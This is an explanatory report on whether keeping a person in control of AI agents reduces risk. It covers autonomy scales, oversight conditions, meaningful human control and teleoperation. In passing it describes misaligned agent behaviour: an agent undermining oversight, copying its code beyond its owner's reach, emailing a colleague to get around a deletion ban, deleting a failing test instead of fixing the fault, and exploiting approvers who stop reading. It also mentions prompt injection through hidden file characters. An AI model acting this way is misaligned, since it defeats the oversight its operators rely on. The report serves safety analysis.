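# Autonomous AI agents and human-operated AI tools: does keeping a person in control reduce risk?

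## Tools, agents and the designs between them

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a flight or repairing a faulty program, with little or no human supervision. A human-operated AI tool computes a result and shows it to a person, who decides what to do and does it. Many products fall between the two. A coding assistant may run a command only after a person approves it, and a surgical robot may move only when a surgeon's hand moves. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have disagreed for well over a decade about whether designs that keep a person in control are safer.

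Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, apparently introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, when he discussed an earlier conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn. He called it "tool mode" or "tool AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly all mental tasks. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives that history, and adds that others had probably proposed the idea before. Karnofsky later put the distinction more sharply in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, quotes the definitions. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation in a form that a person can use: what A is, what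 it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. An agent executes A. Everything before that last step can be identical, so a tool becomes an agent once somebody connects its output to something that acts. (Engineers also call the software that an agent uses, such as a browser or a calculator, its "tools", which is a different sense of the word.)

There is less agreement about "agent". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describe an AI agent as a system that adapts as it performs complex tasks, uses other software and pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines one more broadly as software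 that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. This definition includes a system that checks with its owner before every step, which would hardly count as an agent under the first. It also treats the amount of checking as a separate matter, which makes designs easier to compare. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the company OpenAI, see no clear line and describe degrees of "agenticness". A system has more of it when it pursues harder goals, copes with more complicated surroundings, adapts better to the unexpected and needs less intervention.

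That last component is close to what most people mean by autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person deciding. Capability is what the system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a developer can set on purpose while the capabilities stay the same. The two are easy to confuse because better systems tend to get more freedom.

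Karnofsky's own example was Google Maps. In the passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, he calls it far more intelligent than he is at planning routes. But it only shows a route on a map, and the driver may ignore it. The Knight Institute's essay describes the reverse case, an agent that can do very little but works unsupervised. It can use only a calculator, but it runs all day in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums.

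The operator is the person who directs, approves or supervises the system while it runs. Shavit and colleagues call this person the "user", as distinct from the developer that trains the model and the deployer that builds and runs the product around it. The distinction matters because an operator can use only the controls that a deployer has provided. Some writers also count another AI system that assigns work as a "user", but in the rest of this report an operator is always human.

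### Four things a person may keep

People who give work to an AI system can keep some parts of it and hand over others: choosing the goal, making the plan, carrying out each step, and deciding whether to stop. A taxi passenger, for example, chooses the destination and leaves the route and the driving to the driver, but can still tell him to pull over.

The goal is usually the last decision that people hand over to an AI system. Shavit and colleagues generally assume that people define the goals agents pursue. But a goal stated in plain words leaves many details open, so whoever makes the plan also decides part of the goal. In their example, a person asks an assistant to help bake a good chocolate cake that evening, and the system works out the ingredients, finds sellers, and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. The person chose the goal in one sentence but left the system to decide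 how much to spend and where to shop, though they may well have had views on both.

Engineers describe human control over a system's individual steps in terms of a loop. Bengio and colleagues define "human in the loop" as an approach in which people keep the authority to decide, because they review and approve actions before the system executes them. A person on the loop watches the system and can step in, but the system acts without waiting for approval. A person out of the loop learns of the action later or never. If the operator does nothing, work stops at the next request for approval when they are in the loop but continues when they are on it.

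One of the four powers is to stop the system, which sometimes takes only a switch. Shavit and colleagues call this a crude but critical backstop, and they recommend that a person be able either to withdraw one category of action, for example by revoking access to a bank account, or to shut the agent down entirely. Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. If someone shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations, two people now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that notifies the guests if the agent goes down. Such fallbacks are harder to write for longer and more complex tasks.

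### One task, five designs

Suppose a company's shared storage is nearly full, and an administrator wants to delete the old files. One folder holds signed contracts that nobody has opened for four years but that the company must legally keep for ten. Almost any rule like "delete what nobody uses" would include it. In all five designs the administrator sets the goal, but the designs differ in how they divide the rest of the work between the administrator and the AI.

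| Design | Who makes the plan | Who carries out the deletions | How the administrator can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that lists candidates | The administrator, working from the list | The administrator | By leaving a file alone |
| Assistant that completes commands | The administrator, while the assistant fills in details | The administrator, by running the command | By not running it, or by interrupting it |
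| Agent that asks before each deletion | The agent | The agent, after a yes | By answering no |
| Agent that works while someone watches | The agent | The agent | By pressing stop in time |
| Agent that reports afterwards | The agent | The agent | Only before the next run |

The tool scans the storage and lists, say, 4,000 files with their names, sizes and last-opened dates. The administrator can spot the contracts while reading the list and again while selecting files to delete, and a file listed by mistake does no harm unless it is selected. But this check depends on what the list shows. An administrator might have no reason to question a file called "scan_0412" with a date beside it. Armstrong raises the same difficulty for a tool much more intelligent than its users, because people who choose among a machine's plans depend on how well the machine has summarised them.

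With the assistant, the administrator types the beginning of a delete command and the software suggests the rest. The administrator still starts every action, and nothing runs until they press a key, so they can catch a mistake by reading the completed line first. But one line can delete all 4,000 files, so they get one check instead of the thousands the list offered, and they need some skill to see from the code that the command includes the contracts folder.

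An agent that asks before each deletion makes the plan itself, including deciding what counts as old. The administrator can refuse to delete the contracts when the agent asks about them, but whether that happens depends on how much the request shows and on the administrator's patience. At five seconds a file, 4,000 requests take more than five and a half hours, and Shavit and colleagues warn that people who have to approve many decisions must make each one quickly and so cannot consider it properly. They also note that an agent barred from an action but allowed to send email could persuade an outsider to take the action instead. In the storage example, the agent could email a colleague and ask them to empty the folder, and the administrator would never receive a request.

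If the agent no longer asks questions and the administrator instead has a running log and a stop button, the agent continues unless the administrator stops it. This is difficult when the agent works quickly. An agent that deletes fifty files a second finishes the whole job in eighty seconds, and an administrator who needs ten seconds to notice the word "contract" and react loses 500 files in that time. The administrator has a fair chance of stopping slower work in time, and a better one if the log also shows what the agent will delete next.

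When an agent works overnight and reports in the morning, the administrator cannot prevent its mistakes, only repair them. If the storage system keeps deleted files for thirty days, someone who reads the report carefully can restore the contracts in a few minutes. If it does not, the contracts are lost. Shavit and colleagues conclude from cases like this that actions people can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A retention setting in the storage system, which is separate from the agent, may protect the contracts better than a person watching the log.

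People other than the operator can also catch a mistake. In another of the white paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate purchasing to a system with known faults, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because any of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others.

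### Loss of control and other failures

Losing the contracts permanently would harm the company and might lead to a lawsuit, but it would not be a loss of control in the sense that concerns AI safety researchers. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can perform a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early.

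The agent that deletes the contracts has malfunctioned, because it failed to do what its user intended. If an employee orders it to wipe files that would prove a fraud, that is misuse, and the agent may be working perfectly. An attacker might also turn the agent against its owner by hiding instructions in a document it reads, which is called prompt injection. Shavit and colleagues class this as a vulnerability, separate from both malfunction and misuse. Accidents can also happen when nobody means harm and no software breaks, as when the administrator types the wrong folder name. In all of these cases, somebody can still shut the agent down, work out what happened and restore whatever was backed up.

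After a loss of control, nobody can stop the agent without unacceptable consequences. The white paper suggests this could happen if the agent has copied its code to machines beyond its owner's reach, or if so much depends on it that shutting it down would be like shutting down the electric grid. Malfunction, misuse and accident describe how harm begins, while loss of control is a condition that could follow from more than one of them. Bengio and colleagues place it among the risks from malfunctions, but they acknowledge that somebody could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

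They also distinguish an active form from a passive one. They focus on the active form, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In the passive form, people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society that they gradually lose control, even though no system resists their control. Tools offer no obvious protection against the passive form. An administrator who spends years deleting whatever the tool lists without reading it still performs every step by hand but has little control over what gets deleted.

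Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present for the active form: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the AI system the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources and channels the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Adding an approval step changes the permissions but leaves the model's capabilities and any harmful propensity unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many of the dangerous actions the step covers and how well the reviewer can judge them.

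Two questions remain. The first is whether keeping a person in control makes a loss of control less likely, and by how much, when real operators have limited time and attention. The second is whether the remaining risk disappears or passes to the operators, who may misuse the system, take the blame for its errors or come to harm themselves.

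## Scales of autonomy and the conditions for real control

To study whether human control lowers risk, researchers need a way to describe how much control a person has. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace numbered scales of control to Sheridan and Verplank, whose ten-level scale of 1978 dealt with undersea teleoperation, in which a person at the surface controls a machine underwater. Others have since written scales for cars, AI agents and automation in general. Most begin with a person who does everything and end with a machine that needs nobody, but they aren't interchangeable because they rank different things. The same product can come in the middle of one scale and near the top of another.

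### What each scale ranks

Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. In the version that later writers usually reprint, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers every option at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the person at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

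A single scale of autonomy poorly describes a machine that does a great deal of one kind of work and none of another. A smoke alarm detects and interprets signs of fire without help, but people decide how to respond and then do it. A washing machine carries out the wash its owner chooses. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four stages separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It advises designers to choose the levels mainly by their effect on the person, such as a heavier workload, complacency or a loss of skill, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

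Regulators of self-driving cars have typically used the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels of automation, which depend largely on what the driver still has to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise these levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at level 1 one automated system helps. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, while the driver stays ready to take over. At level 4 nobody needs to intervene as long as the conditions hold, and at level 5 the car can drive in any conditions.

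Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels for AI agents, with a scale from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances and the principal oversees it in all others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and quite limited in what it can do. Some other researchers oppose building such agents at all.

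Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate agents on three things besides autonomy: the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, the range of tasks it can handle, and its efficacy, which is how much it can change its surroundings. Efficacy depends on the size of the agent's effects and on its environment, which, from lowest to highest, can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores zero. Otherwise, each step up in impact or environment adds a point, so an agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same score, E.3, as one with slight control over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this as a rough guide and expect others to adjust the weights.

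Two systems with the same autonomy can therefore differ a lot in the damage they could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign autonomy level A.3 to both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can use a web browser and other software. AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1 because its actions affect only the game, while Claude's is E.3. Waymo's driverless cars are rated A.4 and E.4.

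The best-known levels in *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, measure ability, though Liu and colleagues describe autonomy as a central part of the scheme too. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, an "Emerging" system performs like an unskilled person, a "Competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the levels above it require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally better performance than any human. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaGo can reach the 99th percentile as a narrow system without being generally capable.

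*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) or observer (L5). "Operator" is narrower here than usual and covers only a user who directs all of the work. The paper illustrates the levels with a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The agent's model, software and request are the same at every level. At L1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. At L2 they divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's. At L3 the agent makes the plan and asks for the user's expertise and preferences, and the user can change the work only by sending requests. At L4 the agent asks only when it gets stuck, for example at a login page, or reaches an action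 that the user has marked for approval. At L5 the agent writes the whole report alone, and the user has an activity log and an off-switch.

None of these schemes has become the standard, and there is still no agreement on what counts as an agent. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) compares the definitions used by two leading companies. OpenAI calls agents systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic requires that the language model direct its own process and its own use of software. A model that works through a fixed sequence of steps written by a programmer could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent rate "agenticness" on autonomy and four other dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time. They warn that researchers who use the same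 word may be evaluating quite different systems, so a finding about "agents" in one study may not apply to those in another.

### One coding agent on seven scales

Some coding agents normally ask for permission but let the user turn these requests off. Liu and colleagues list these settings, nicknamed "YOLO" modes (for "you only live once"), among the risks specific to coding assistants. Suppose a developer asks such an agent to find and fix the fault that makes a program fail one of its tests. The agent can change files, run commands and use the internet. After approving twenty commands one by one, the developer turns on automatic approval, and the agent works for another forty minutes while its commands scroll up the screen. The developer can still interrupt it or type a new instruction at any moment, but the agent no longer waits for approval.

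| Scale | What it ranks | The agent with automatic approval on |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who makes a decision, and who hears about it | Level 7 of 10, up from 5 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation of four separate stages of work | High at all four stages; before, the developer had the final choice of action |
| SAE driving levels, by analogy | What the driver still has to do, and in which conditions | Level 2, 3 or 4 |
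| Morris and colleagues | Ability compared with skilled adults | Same as before |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Between L4 and L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from the principal, with three other ratings kept apart | A.3 or A.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Risk, from twelve dimensions that include autonomy | Medium or high |

The move from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale skips level 6 because the developer never gets a set time in which to veto a command. Parasuraman and colleagues' stages give a more exact description of the change, which affects only the choice of action. The agent was already reading the files, working out what was wrong and running the commands. It was also already proposing each action, but the developer used to accept or refuse it.

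The switch doesn't change the agent's level on Morris and colleagues' performance scale, because it makes the agent no better at programming. Much of the disagreement among the other scales comes from whether they treat autonomy as a capability or a design choice. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which the agent had before anyone touched the switch. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice, so the switch matters a great deal on their scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity but define their levels by what the principal does, so both A.3 and A.4 are defensible.

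The agent also fits awkwardly into Feng and colleagues' roles. This developer can still give the agent input, which an L5 observer cannot do, but no longer signs off consequential actions as an L4 approver would. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a decision for whoever builds the agent, whereas here a user changed it in a second, halfway through a task.

That causes a problem for their proposal that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. A tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user present and rate it L5 if it succeeded often enough. If it did not, the tester would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it did. The coding agent would stall at the first command and get a lower rating if its questions were switched on, but it might finish and get L5 if they were off. A certificate would have to specify the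 setting or rate the agent by the freest setting it offers, even for people who never use that setting.

The SAE levels are ambiguous in a different way. The agent's maker might tell users to watch the screen throughout, which resembles level 2, or only to be ready if the agent needs them, which resembles level 3. A developer who goes out to lunch while the agent runs is treating it as level 4. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, autonomy scores 2 out of 3 if a person can intervene while the agent acts, and 3 if nobody oversees it in real time. Any single score of 3 puts the whole system in the highest of three risk tiers, so the agent could go from medium to high risk because its user left the room, with no change to the software.

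### What a level leaves out

Two developers might turn on automatic approval for the same agent. One runs it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the project with no internet connection, and the other runs it on a laptop that holds the passwords for the company's live servers. The user has the same role in both cases, but the second agent can do far more harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the same model can have a very different profile with different software or in a different environment. But their categories of simulated, mediated and physical environments do not cover every case. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in a mediated environment, where people turn its output into effects. Once the developer stops approving commands, no person stands between the coding agent and a customer database, so the environment is no longer mediated, but the database is not a simulation or a physical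 object either.

Liu and colleagues go further and score permissions directly, including what an agent may do, how many systems it can reach and how many people a failure would affect. This can put a system with little autonomy in the high-risk tier. Their example is a decision support system that only advises a doctor or a financial professional. They place it at L1 or L2, and it averages 1.42 out of 3 across the twelve dimensions. But it handles regulated data, which scores a 3, and that score alone puts it in the high-risk tier.

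Such scores depend on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues admit. For example, they give commerce agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score in their rubric for systems that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, and that change alone would move these agents from medium risk to high.

Speed gets less attention. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, the person has a limited time to veto, but the scale does not distinguish a limit of ten seconds from one of a day. Liu and colleagues do not include speed among their twelve dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention it only as a possible addition to their efficacy ratings, along with the scale and reversibility of an action's effects. Liu and colleagues do score reversibility, which determined whether the contracts the overnight agent deleted could be quickly restored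 or were permanently lost.

The levels also depend on people doing the job assigned to them. Feng and colleagues worry that an L4 user will lose interest and approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with goals of its own could take advantage of this. They also point out that a test may show that an L5 agent can earn money by itself and an L4 agent cannot, even though the L4 agent needed only one simple approval. They consider the two about equally risky in practice. Users can also misunderstand their job. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent.

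Human factors researchers have had similar doubts about the older scales. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so the models' predictions fail to match what happens in real ones. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A developer who turns on automatic approval, for example, goes from reading one proposed command and answering yes or no to following a stream of commands that have already run. These are different tasks, and a person could be good at one and bad at the other.

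One experiment suggests that making an agent less autonomous does not always give its user more control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people let an agent speak for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had first supplied personal information, including facts they did not want the others to know. One version of the agent asked them to approve every message, another sent everything without asking, and a third asked only when a separate model detected something that might be sensitive.

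People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, and they were better at spotting private information in what the agent wrote. Perceived control differed by 0.48 on the survey measure (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Privacy concern and trust in the agent did not differ significantly between people who approved everything and people who approved nothing. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the results don't cover people who have used the agent for months. The result also depends on the detector, because the agent sends a message without asking if the detector misses a secret in it.

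### Four conditions for effective oversight

A scale can record that a user has a stop button, but whether the button prevents any harm depends on the person and the situation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what they take to be the main purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions:

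- causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see what to do and when;
- self-control: they can decide on an action and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, as their role requires.

A person who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does a person with a broken stop button, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". The developer's interrupt key works, so the developer has real power over the forty-minute run as a whole. The developer has much less power over any single command, since Sterz and colleagues note that a person may be unable to act if the chance to override lasts a split second. Backups would restore some of this power.

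The scrolling commands give the developer some epistemic access, but it comes late and only if they can read code. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the job, but sometimes even an expert will not have that. Liu and colleagues describe an attack, which the company Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025, that used invisible characters in configuration files to manipulate coding assistants. A developer could read such a file carefully and see nothing wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest a few remedies for weak access, such as letting the overseer slow the system down or using software to pick out the outputs that need review, much as the third agent did for Zhang and colleagues' participants.

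People can lack self-control in this sense through no fault of their own. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles has so little to do that their mind inevitably wanders, and the oversight stops being effective. Forty minutes of routine commands could easily have the same effect. The developer freely chose to turn the questions off, but that choice took only a moment, and they have to oversee the whole run.

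The developer presumably does not intend for the agent to do any damage. But they also want the program to pass its test by the end of the day, and stopping to check a doubtful command takes time. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to guard against unfair recommendations from an AI system and also invite only the best candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the same four conditions and concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

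A developer who stays at the desk, understands the commands and keeps backups may well meet all four conditions. One who goes to lunch does not, because they don't know what the agent is doing and cannot reach the key. Turning the questions back on would help less than it seems to, because the developer could refuse any command but might still approve them all unread. Finding out how common this is requires measuring approval rates and error rates.

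The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, so in their view an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. An overseer without power or knowledge is therefore both a poor safeguard and a poor person to blame. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This finding concerns how overseers feel and does not show how many crashes a better-placed overseer would prevent.

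Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a person overseeing a factory robot needs a different kind of power from one overseeing a university admissions program. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This makes the conditions widely usable, but two inspectors could apply them to the same job and disagree. The conditions also don't provide a way to estimate how much a better log or a faster stop button would lower the chance of an accident.

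European lawmakers arrived at a similar list. Sterz and colleagues examined Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in the version the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. These requirements correspond fairly well to causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Little in the article corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with what people do. The article also does not mention the system's input, an omission that would matter for a coding agent that had read a file with hidden instructions.

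### Meaningful human control

Philosophers reached the same problem through the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Some legal scholars insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it begins, while another writer thought NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks could be enough.

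In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of such control. They argue that being in the loop is not enough to put a person in control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have so little information that they simply press a button when a light goes on. Even someone whose actions affect the outcome may be unable to understand what the machine can do.

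Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, which apply to the system and everyone who designs and runs it, not just the person at the controls. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A car they mention failed to respond to a fact in 2016 when, in autonomous mode, it mistook a large white truck for a piece of the sky, and the driver died. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. They base their account on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, "guidance control", from which Sterz and colleagues also took their idea of self-control.

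The coding agent could do exactly what it was told and still fail the tracking condition. For example, it could delete the failing test when the developer wanted a program that works. If the agent instead repairs the fault, and stops when it finds that the repair would alter customers' records, it is responding both to the developer's reasons and to the facts, and it could do so without the developer present. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that a driver can switch between manual and automatic driving, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. These cars are a close parallel to an agent with an approval switch.

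A log may show who turned on automatic approval, but that may not be enough for tracing, because the person may not have known that the setting also covered commands sent to outside servers. If so, they were in no position to appreciate what the agent could do, and they had very little control over it. The tracing condition also allows an action to be traced to the people who decided what the setting covers, and they might be better candidates.

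A developer who goes to lunch while an agent runs does not meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but the agent might still be under meaningful human control. Similarly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that an agent can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that high autonomy and human control can go together. The first pair use "control" to mean supervision, while the second use it to mean that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons.

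Sterz and colleagues' conditions are probably more useful to a company deciding whether to rely on a supervisor, because managers can check most of them before anything goes wrong. They can test the stop button, time the commands and see whether the supervisor is reading them. Tracking is much harder to check, because an agent that has responded well to its users' reasons in familiar work may not do so in a new situation, and that uncertainty is usually why the company wanted a supervisor.

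## Teleoperation: a person controls the machine from a distance

A company that cannot predict how an agent will behave in a new situation could instead have a person make the decisions remotely. People have long controlled machines this way in places that are hard to reach, such as the sea floor, and now do so with some cars, hotel robots and surgical instruments. In the simplest kind of teleoperation, the machine only copies the operator's commands. It has no policy, meaning no rule of its own for turning what it senses into what it does, so it cannot pursue a goal that its operator doesn't share. Most teleoperated machines today do more than copy commands, largely because of the distance between the operator and the machine.

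### The control cycle

Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of slides for a robotics textbook, lists seven components of a teleoperated system. The operator has a display and a control device. The machine has sensors, a controller, a power supply and effectors, which are the parts that act, such as wheels or grippers. A communication link joins the two sides. Suppose a remote driver is steering a car along a street when a child steps off the pavement:

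1. The car's cameras record the street.
2. The car sends the video over a mobile network.
3. A screen in the control room shows the picture.
4. The driver notices the child and decides to brake.
5. The driver presses a pedal, and the command travels back over the network.
6. The car's controller applies the brakes, and the cameras record the result.

New pictures arrive many times a second, but each is already out of date when the driver sees it. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so after a delay of 250 milliseconds it is about 3.5 metres further down the road than the picture shows. The command to brake then needs time to arrive. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven driverless-vehicle companies, information takes 300 milliseconds to get from a vehicle belonging to the company Motional to its remote staff, and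 80 milliseconds to get back. A car at 50 km/h would cover 5.3 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while any driver reacts. (Motional's staff only advise the car, so the delay matters less to them than it would to a remote driver.)

A faster network would shorten only part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) recorded about 250 seconds of remote driving and found that the car could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond to the steering wheel. The paper attributes this delay largely to the car's own control and steering systems. It considers the car safe to operate below 20 km/h, though at 20 km/h the car would travel about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

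Remote drivers also perceive less than they would in the car. Murphy compares their view to looking through a keyhole. They don't feel the car tilt or a wheel touch the kerb, and they can get sick because they see movement that their inner ears don't sense.

### From steering to giving advice

In direct driving, the operator does all the steering, acceleration and braking, and every correction must pass through the whole cycle. Operators can avoid some of these corrections by setting waypoints, places the machine must pass through, or by choosing a path and letting the machine follow it. Amit Rosenzweig, founder of the teleoperation company Ottopia, describes two versions in The Robot Report. The operator either picks from all the possible paths the vehicle sends or draws one. The vehicle can still brake for an obstacle without waiting for the network.

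Rosenzweig thinks this is the safest way to help a self-driving car through complicated roadworks. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his reasoning is sound. A quarter of a second's delay in braking could injure someone, but the same delay in choosing a path through a row of cones does little harm, because the path may stay valid for many seconds.

Remote assistance leaves even more to the machine. The vehicle drives itself, requests help from a person when it is uncertain, and decides whether and how to act on the answer. Aurora's driverless trucks work this way (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A specialist can advise a truck about an unusual road closure, for example, but the truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. The specialist cannot steer, brake or accelerate.

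These designs give the operator very different powers. A direct driver controls every movement, an operator who chooses paths controls the plan, and a remote assistant may not be in the loop at all. Waymo, which runs the largest fleet of the companies that gave figures to Senator Markey, wrote to him that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers.

### How delay affects operators

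Operators tend to slow down when there is a delay, but this only partly makes up for it. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot under different levels of delay (apparently ten people at six levels each, judging from the statistics). As the delay grew, they drove more slowly but still strayed further from the path. Setting aside differences between individuals, delay accounted for 67% of the variation in speed and 81% of the variation in deviation from the path.

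Earlier results varied with the task. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes an experiment by Blissing and colleagues in which people drove real cars around a slalom course while wearing headsets that delayed their view. The drivers compensated by changing how they drove, though the tests were short. In experiments by Jennings and colleagues, helicopter pilots flew worse when either their view or their controls were delayed, and longer delays made simulator sickness more frequent and more intense.

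A delay in remote control can take even a slow vehicle out of its lane. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports this failure with a half-second delay at 1.2 metres per second, which is slower than most people walk. On a banked road, the inner wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border across three trials. The vehicle's errors were substantially smaller when software assisted the operator by taking over some of the control.

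Delay would be a problem even for a perfectly attentive operator. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaced the person with an automatic controller that always responds in the same way, and tested it 30 times per condition in a driving simulation. The controller's performance also deteriorated as delay increased.

*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports on a man who drove using a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands. The average lag was 200 milliseconds in a simulated town, 750 on a real obstacle course and 1,333 at a test site called Mcity. Longer lags were associated with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.95. But this was one driver doing three different tasks, so lag may not explain all of the difference in scores.

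Experiments can also leave out the worst failures. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), nine people tested a system meant to help them drive despite delays. The researchers counted a run as valid only if the vehicle did not roll over, did not leave the road for five seconds and averaged at least 18 km/h. These criteria are reasonable for comparing ways of steering, but anyone estimating accident risk would want to know how many runs the researchers discarded.

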